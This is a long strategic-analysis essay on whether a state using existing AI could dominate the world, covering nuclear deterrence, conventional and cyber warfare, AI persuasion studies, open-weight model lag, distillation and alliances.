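An attacker that can't find every weapon might try to block the order to use them. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications stations. Some countries bury command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI can't do much about these bunkers, because they are hard to destroy even when the attacker knows where they are.

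Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. Vulnerabilities almost certainly exist, and even an attack that only delayed a response could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers. But the attacker can't rehearse on the real network without risking a war, so it would have to practise on a copy built from whatever its spies had learned about one of the best-guarded systems in the world.

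Some countries have also arranged to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. It may contain an order to fire back. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand for the same purpose. Cutting a country's communications to prevent retaliation might therefore trigger it.

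Missile defence has to stop whatever survives, which means tracking warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and telling them apart from decoys. The decoys usually cost much less than the interceptors sent to destroy them. AI could help identify the decoys, but it needs good data on them, and the rival can stage tests to make that data misleading. Winter-Levy mentions talk of the United States spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's. A rival might also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia, for example, is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

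### How confident an attacker could be

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly argue that a president couldn't be certain a first strike would work. If advisers said that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, the president would have to decide whether to believe them. Nobody can test a first strike in advance, and the AI's errors would be hardest to spot where China had fooled it. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), which summarises the interview, concludes that even a 95% effective strike wouldn't change much, because the surviving 5% of weapons could still do vast damage.

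They were mostly discussing AI much stronger than today's, so their argument is even stronger for existing AI. They allow that the answer could change if one side's AI improved too quickly for others to respond, but that exception doesn't apply here because the claim is only about existing AI.

A state with strong epistemics would probably be less likely to launch such an attack, because an honest intelligence service would tell the president how much it didn't know about decoys.

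Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think near-certainty is unnecessary because losing 2 cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, a state that could destroy 90% of a rival's weapons would gain something even if it never attacked, because its threats would be more believable. Critics reply that no leader would accept retaliation from the remaining 10%.

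A better first-strike capability might win a state some concessions over a disputed island. To dominate the world, however, the state would have to make its rivals give up their independence, and a government facing that demand has much less to lose by firing its last ten warheads. The attacker would also have to succeed against every nuclear rival. If it had a 90% chance of disarming each of eight nuclear powers, and the chances were independent, it would disarm them all only 43% of the time. Even that figure is probably too high, because the others would be on high alert after the first attack.

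Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be justifiably confident of winning such a race, because it can't be sure what its rivals know, what they have stolen, or whether systems that work in tests will work against an enemy. In 2023 the United States discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside its critical infrastructure for years. If it had judged its lead secure in 2022, it would have done so without knowing about them.

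Much of Drexler's uncertainty is about what the next generation of AI will do. If AI stayed at its present level, states could judge each other's models fairly well, often by buying access to them, but they would still be unsure what a rival had built around those models. Drexler also concedes that the gap between two sides could eventually grow so large that one could dominate the other. He thinks getting close to that point would be dangerous, since a nuclear power that believed it was about to lose everything might attack while it still could.

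### The case that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He compares it to the US-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to produce a comparable lead within a few years.

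In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue many opponents but would still be deterred by nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome those weapons as well. A decisive strategic advantage requires a strategic monopoly, which they suggest might come from making the ocean transparent, locating every mobile launcher or building a nearly perfect missile defence. They also think rivals would try to sabotage any AI project that looked likely to succeed.

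Neither work claims that existing AI could do this. Aschenbrenner's new weapons depend on superintelligent researchers to invent them and robots to build them in factories that multiply rapidly. His Gulf War example also depends on hardware that Iraq lacked, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Pimpale's argument is more modest, so it is harder to dismiss. He thinks a first strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. With cheap engineering, a state could put enough radar satellites in orbit to watch for submarine wakes and launcher movements, follow the submarines with underwater drones, and station tens of thousands of interceptors in space. He doesn't assume better robots. Existing AI can do some engineering, so part of his argument applies to it.

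But the cost savings would have to be huge. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender would run out of money first. The interceptor's price would have to fall by 90% for the defender to break even. Two American rocket companies he examines spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, their costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds.

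Existing AI would save much less. The software company described earlier got about 50% more output from its developers, which would cut the cost of each piece of work by a third. If all research and administration at the rocket companies became a third cheaper, total costs would fall by 16% to 23%, and the $10 million interceptor would cost about $8 million. Pimpale rightly adds that engineers also work in production and that parts would get cheaper. But even if every cost fell by a third, including metal and fuel, the interceptor would still cost $6.7 million.

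| Proposed step | What it needs | Could existing AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find launchers in data that a state already collects | Fast image and signal analysis | Partly, but decoys and netting still work |
| Make the ocean transparent | Huge numbers of satellites, sensors and underwater drones | It could analyse the data, but someone has to build and protect the sensors |
| Put tens of thousands of interceptors in space | Far cheaper engineering and production | Only a small part of the saving |
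| Build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile | Rapidly multiplying robot factories | No |
| Sabotage nuclear forces with millions of mouse-sized drones | New inventions and mass production | No |
| Destroy a country's infrastructure with a cyberweapon | Reliable attacks on well-defended networks | Unproven |

### Conventional war

A state that couldn't disarm its nuclear rivals might still hope to beat them in a non-nuclear war. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines how AI would change four contests: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, central versus local command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence.

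They expect quantity to matter more relative to quality, because AI makes cheap uncrewed weapons more capable. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their example of 300 superb aircraft fighting 950 simpler ones. When Lanchester's law, which also gave the tank figures for 1940, accounts for quality, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. If each of the better aircraft is nine times as effective as a simpler one, the smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The larger force has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins with about 300 aircraft left.

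This law is discouraging for a state that relies on skill. Ukraine's AI guidance makes each drone about five times as likely to reach its target, but under the law, a rival without it could compensate with √5, or about 2.2, times as many drones. A state that concentrated its forces as Germany did in 1940 could do better, but it would still need many weapons, so its manufacturing capacity might matter more than its AI models.

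Burdette and colleagues expect deception to improve along with sensors. AI could direct large numbers of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. They call such a system a "fog of war machine". Much of this seems possible with existing AI, and a well-coordinated army would probably be better at it. But deception mainly helps an army survive, so it helps a defender at least as much as an attacker.

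They expect the best armies to keep letting senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them. AI makes both levels more capable, but a unit at the front will still know things that headquarters doesn't. They think AI could eventually favour the defence in cyberspace by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws, although attackers would always be able to get into some networks.

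The study considers what happens when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck, which existing AI has not done. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's reprint of its findings, some of these opportunities are already available. The reprint also includes a warning that the United States should not count on an unassailable lead from moving first and should expect opponents to adapt. ScienceBlog reports the study's conclusion that the advantage may go to whoever manages the transition best. That supports the second premise, but managing the transition best could mean winning a war at lower cost rather than ruling the world.

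In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) doubts that even a much more intelligent army could win easily. He argues that a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and wins only if the defender has concentrated its forces in the other place. If the defender decides by tossing a coin, the attacker wins half the time, however intelligent it is.

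Most generals, though, act from habit rather than at random. A model might find their habits, as the German officer who played the French in the 1940 war games did. A state with good analysts could gain a great deal from this until its rival noticed. In Weisiger's reading, the Germans took a tremendous risk in 1940 that happened to succeed. A better intelligence might pick the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

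He also argues that no amount of intelligence can "reason around a well-prepared defense". If troops are dispersed, under cover and ready to give up ground, an attacker may suffer heavy losses even if it finds the way through that minimizes them. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jammers and nets. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other's main target, so the attacker must keep replacing it and is again limited by how fast its factories can produce.

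Weisiger thinks AI would widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones. A state that used existing AI very well might therefore defeat several weaker countries that have no nuclear weapons. This would bring it closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, but it would then have to govern those countries. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. Existing AI could help an occupier translate documents and recognise faces, but it wouldn't give people a reason to accept foreign rule.

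### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks might avoid these obstacles, since they need no factories and cross oceans instantly. Existing AI has also improved at them very quickly. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests of an Anthropic model on a simulated company network. Taking over the network involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the model became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

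A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). That version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Newer models are probably even better, given that OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk.

The simulated networks were small and had no one defending them. The model started with access to them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A model that succeeds 60% of the time will almost always get in if it can retry freely, but a failed attempt on a real military network may alert the people guarding it. An attacker that had one chance at each of five such networks, and needed to breach them all at once, would succeed about 8% of the time even if they were as poorly defended as the simulated ones. The institute says it can't tell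 how these results would carry over to well-defended systems.

An attacker that gets into a network also has to keep control of it. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 important machines, and each day the defenders find and clean 10% of those it still controls. After 30 days the attacker has about 42. To hold all 1,000, it would have to break into another 100 every day while the defenders fixed the flaws it was using. AI could speed up both the attacks and the repairs.

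The Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure kept their access for years, so secret access can last much longer than this example suggests. But they kept it partly by doing nothing obvious. An attacker that turns off a power grid shows the victim which systems to search. Stealing information over many years may be a better use of this access, and an organised state with existing AI could probably steal a great deal.

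A large enough cyberattack could still hurt a country badly. Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have never broadly disabled a society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. That record mostly predates the strongest AI models, so it is weaker evidence than it was. But he also points out that hackers have no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to a network, and many critical systems are built that way. Even if an attack cut off a country's electricity, its nuclear-armed submarines at sea could still retaliate.

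### Persuasion

A state that could persuade a rival's citizens or leaders to do what it wanted might not need to fight that rival. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people testing whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

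AI moved people's ratings about 13 points towards its side, compared with a chat about something neutral. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by 8.3 points, and ordinary people moved them by 4.7. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

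The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap slightly but didn't close it. The AI lost its whole advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. It had normally written 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, so it seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Any state with a similar model can produce just as many words, so the skill is easy to copy.

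Holding such conversations with a whole country would be cheap. Six messages of that length come to about 2,400 tokens. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, a state could generate enough text for conversations with 50 million voters for less than $10 million. The participants had agreed to have a conversation, and getting voters to do the same would be harder. If only 5% of voters spent 14 minutes with a foreign government's chatbot, the average rating across the electorate would move by about 0.65 points.

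That could matter in a very close referendum. But participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, while voters would have months to hear from the other side, which could use AI too. People could also change their opinion about a policy and still be unwilling to obey another country. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or officials to act against their core interests, and he expects people who suspect foreign AI propaganda to become more nationalistic.

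A state would have a better chance if people in rival countries already used its models. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and a government that controlled a popular chatbot could slant its answers to an audience it already had. Democracies would be more exposed to this than China or North Korea, which can block foreign services. The slant would have to be slight, because researchers could ask the chatbot the same questions as everyone else and publish the answers. The rival would still have its nuclear weapons, and once researchers exposed the slant, it could move its officials to an open-weight model within weeks.

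## Whether the advantage would grow or be copied

A state that can't overcome its nuclear-armed rivals now might do so later if its lead kept growing. Its economy could pull further ahead each year until it outproduced the rest of the world. But that would probably take decades, giving its rivals time to copy what worked.

### How short a lead could be enough

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a short lead could be decisive if progress were fast enough. He guessed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have been a strong favourite against the entire world of 1910. No state ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but he assumed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution. A lead of between four months and three years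 would then give as large an advantage as a 30-year lead would have given before.

A technological lead is worth less without the economy that normally supports it. One participant in the discussion of his essay doubted the example on these grounds, arguing that the Europe of 1910 couldn't have kept the German tanks of 1939 running because it couldn't produce enough petrol or good enough steel.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how anyone could stay three years ahead. In his model, each project can publish its inventions or hoard them, and everyone can use the published ones. The project with the most hoarded inventions is ahead, even if the rest of the world invents far more. He expected research to speed up much more than spying and leaks. He noted that the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, even with the help of spies.

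Kokotajlo had started from Christiano's forecast of fast but gradual progress. Christiano objected that hoarding technology is expensive. An AI project must buy chips, electricity and access to other firms' private technology. Its competitors sell access to their inventions and spend the money developing more, so a project that refuses to sell soon has less technology than they do. Kokotajlo replied that investors often fund AI companies for years without a profit. But he came to see that in a very fast-growing economy, investors who could afford the leading project one year might be too poor to fund it three years later.

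Kokotajlo then found a different mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret inventions and its rivals make 100 a year, so they need three years to catch up. If AI lets the rivals make 1,000 a year, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret inventions. That is very hard if the project gets 90% of its new ideas from public research that everyone can use, as in his illustration.

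Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed much less about states. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead, and he expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerated. Kokotajlo pointed out that a government can fund a secret project by taxing its firms while they go on trading with the world, so it avoids much of the cost of hoarding.

Neither argument does much to support the case for a state with only existing AI, because both depend on progress becoming much faster. If today's models made other research 50% faster, a state would need a lead of about 20 years to match the 30-year lead in Kokotajlo's comparison. Kokotajlo's mistake matters less under a freeze, because a lead would shrink more slowly. But keeping a method of government secret for 20 years would be very hard.

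### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant by growing richer. If its share of world output is s and it grows g faster than everyone else, the ratio s/(1 − s) rises by a factor of e^(gt) over t years. The time it takes to go from a share of s₀ to s₁ is therefore

t = (1/g) × ln[(s₁/(1 − s₁)) / (s₀/(1 − s₀))]

A country that starts with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, and grows 3 percentage points faster than the rest of the world needs about 37 years to reach half of world output and about 110 years to reach 90%.

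Existing AI probably couldn't sustain a growth gap of 3 points for that long, because better use of a fixed set of models raises output once and then stops adding growth. If a state with 25% of world output raised the output of its whole economy by 50%, as the software company did with its developers, and no other country gained anything, its share would rise to 33%. Starting from 25%, it would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's to reach half, and multiply it by 27 to reach 90%.

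Growth would stay higher if existing AI permanently sped up research. If a country's growth came entirely from its own research and AI raised that growth from 2% to 3% a year, while the rest of the world stayed at 2%, the country would need about 110 years to reach half of world output. This calculation also assumes that its rivals wouldn't benefit from its research by reading its scientific papers or buying its products during that time.

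*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reaches a more dramatic conclusion, but only for a world with AGI. Forethought notes that if all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of world output don't change. AGI could break this pattern because countries could use their output to build more chips and robots, which would serve as additional workers. Those workers would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating.

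Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Larger economies grow faster under this equation. By the time one country has grown tenfold, a country that started at half its size has grown by only about 80%. The leader eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much, as Forethought acknowledges.

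Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. If the United States had 25% of world output and refused to trade, the other 75% could outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share if it led in AGI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

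The objection that worries Forethought most is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and foreign factories would do much of the manufacturing. To prevent copying, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Forethought thinks this would take a "concerted and well-coordinated effort", and doubts that the United States is coordinated enough now.

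Coordination could matter a great deal if AGI arrives. Existing AI can't start accelerating growth, because it can't replace most workers or build its own factories. A well-coordinated state that stopped trading to protect its lead in existing AI would lose the benefits of trade without getting the accelerating growth that might justify the loss.

### How quickly rivals get the same models

Rivals don't have to steal a leading model if they can download one that is nearly as good. The best open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months (Edwards and Emberson 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about three months for October 2025, so it hasn't been steadily closing.

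A more recent count by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, described in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, covers models released up to December 2026. Most of the major open models were two to six months behind proprietary models when they came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

These figures probably understate the gap. Edwards and Emberson found that open models were 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

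The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months.

The American lead may also be less secure than it looks. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on several important tests (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Those tests don't show whether Amodei was wrong about cyber capabilities, but they suggest a government shouldn't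 plan on a lead of several years.

Running the best open models is harder than downloading them. Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser, recommends 64 or more AI chips for running the open model Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A poor country might therefore remain well behind, but a great power could easily get 64 chips.

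Even if AI stayed at its present level, this kind of copying could continue until other developers matched today's best model. At recent rates, every major power could have an open model about as good as today's best within a year.

### What distillation explains

Many American officials blame China's progress on distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developers need enough of the stronger model's answers, but not its parameters. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major driver of that progress and argues that it makes export controls on chips insufficient to keep a strategic lead.

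He cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers taught one of Meta's Llama models to follow instructions for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama itself. But the researchers started from a model Meta had already paid to train, so the saving is smaller than it looks.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that distillation explains only part of China's progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation would help explain how firms with so much less compute stay close. But Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's ability, and credits Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and architecture.

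*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, takes a position between these views. It argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and that distillation shortens the expensive final stretch from a strong model to a nearly leading one. It predicts that enforcement will make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive but will not stop state-backed distillation.

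The American government has already struggled to get its own firms to act together on this. Less than a week after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation and suggested it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Nvidia's chief executive then published a letter opposing restrictions on open models. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI. Forethought predicts a similar conflict of interests, in which firms in the leading country resist measures meant to protect its lead.

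If a better-coordinated government did stop distillation, its rivals would have to find the missing techniques themselves, which might delay them by some months. The delay would be fairly short if Interconnects is right about Kimi K3.

### Copying an organisation

A model is much easier to copy than a well-run ministry. Ding's and Horowitz's work suggests that the training, procedures and habits needed to use a technology spread more slowly than the technology itself. Business surveys show a similar pattern for AI. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that open models had come close to closed ones on many tests, but 73% of large companies had adopted closed models and only 57% had adopted open ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to how hard open models are to deploy, manage and govern, since the user is responsible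 for hardware, security and updates.

Some of a government's methods would still be easy to copy. Rivals could read its published rules, hire its retired officials and buy from the same software companies. A document explaining how a tax office checks a model's work might be more useful to a rival than the model itself. But the rival would also need inspectors who could do the checking and a finance minister willing to let them overrule the model.

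Kokotajlo gives the example of Britain, which passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. He argues that a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project does. A government-wide reform is more like the economy, because hundreds of thousands of officials and suppliers have to know about it to take part.

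Suppose a state takes six years to reorganise around existing AI. Its rival waits three years until the benefits are obvious, then reorganises in four and a half by avoiding the first state's mistakes. The leader is then the only one with a fully reformed government for just a year and a half. If the rival is badly run and takes nine years to reorganise, the leader has six years.

Six years is a long time to fight a war or build up an arsenal, but a short time for faster economic growth to change a state's position. If the leader's economy grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's for six years, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 28.5%. The third premise could therefore be true even if the fourth is false, because a state might reform successfully before its rivals and still not have enough time to turn that lead into dominance.

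### Alliances against the leader

A state that wants to dominate the world also has to be stronger than its rivals combined. Suppose it has 25% of the world's weapons and an alliance against it has the other 75%. Under Lanchester's law, the state's weapons would have to be nine times as effective as the alliance's (0.75/0.25, squared) for the two sides to be equal. Ukraine's AI guidance made drones about five times as likely to reach their targets, which is a large gain, but only for one type of weapon.

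Alliances often fight badly, though. If poor coordination kept half the alliance's weapons out of the fighting, the leader's weapons would have to be only 2.25 times as effective as the alliance's. A single well-run state could have a real advantage over twelve governments that disagree about strategy, which is one of the better arguments that coordination matters. The leader would still have to deal with the allies' nuclear weapons.

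Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about how easily such alliances form. Kokotajlo pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the first together, but they rarely join forces. He also thought an alliance would have to keep its research from the leader, which is very hard for a large and varied group. Christiano expected the alliance to look much like the ordinary world economy, where firms and countries already share technology by trading it.

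An alliance against a state using existing AI would have less need for secrets, because its members could already get similar models. They would mainly need to pool weapons, chips and money. They could also stop trading with the leader. Forethought notes that no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself, and that losing access to foreign suppliers could badly reduce output for a time. The leader's AI would keep working, but the leader would have trouble replacing worn-out chips.

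How other countries respond depends partly on how threatened they feel. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states ally against threats, which depend on a rival's intentions and distance as well as its power. But William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argues that the American lead after the Cold War was too large for others to balance, and that America's potential challengers had closer neighbours to worry about. A state that used AI quietly to improve its tax collection and intelligence might not provoke an alliance for years.

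The state would find it much harder to go on to dominate the world without provoking an opposing coalition. Germany's conquests provoked a strong one. Kokotajlo guesses that the Axis in 1941 was about 300 Elo points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would give it roughly a 15% chance of winning.

The leader's allies might become nervous too. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects to be left out later has a reason not to join at the start. A shared ideology or a binding commitment might reassure them, but a state seeking to dominate the world would struggle to make such a commitment believable.

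### How long a reform has before newer models overtake it

So far we have assumed that rivals are copying a state whose AI doesn't change. If AI keeps improving, a badly organised rival may overtake that state by using a newer model.

Epoch AI scores the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 129 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, at 158. A ministry that began a three-year reform built around GPT-4o in November 2024 would finish in November 2027. Less than halfway through, its rivals could buy a model that scored 29 points higher, a gap more than three times the average between open and closed models in 2026.

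The rate of progress gives a rough idea of how much better organisation is worth. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate that the length of task closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months, and that of open models every 3.9 months. If one state gets R times as much as its rival from the same model, and new models double what the rival gets every d months, the rival draws level with a model that is

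d × log₂(R)

months newer.

| How much more the reformed state gets from a model | Doubling every 3.9 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 months | 3 months | 14 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 5.5 months | 24 months |
| 5 times | 9 months | 13 months | 56 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 18 months | 80 months |

The first two rates are probably too fast for government work. They come mostly from software tasks, and an office that can give a model a task twice as long doesn't necessarily get twice as much done. The slower 24-month rate is only a guess. Even at that rate, a state with the software company's 50% gain would lose its advantage over a rival whose model was 14 months newer.

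A reformed state can usually switch to newer models too. Clean records, secure networks and officials who check answers properly would remain useful with almost any model. Work specific to one model, such as fine-tuning it or learning its typical mistakes, would lose value. For example, an inspector who knows that the old model confuses two customs codes may not notice when the new one makes up a code. Because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, rivals would pull far ahead mainly if the state had tied itself to one model or lacked the chips to run a newer one.

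A rival with exclusive access to a new model could still gain a temporary lead. Elbaum recommends that the Pentagon put liaisons inside American AI companies and arrange to use breakthrough models before their public release. He also wants a system for quickly adapting each model with fresh military data and testing its safety. If others catch up within four to seven months of a release, a head start of a few months could help an army a good deal if it adopts a model in three weeks, but will not help if adoption takes three years.

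If AI progress slowed sharply, newer models would be less likely to make a long reform obsolete, but rivals would have more time to copy it. If progress continues at its recent pace, the best-organised state will probably be one that can replace its models every few months without disrupting everything else. It might stay ahead for years that way, but most of its later gains would come from models that didn't exist when it began.
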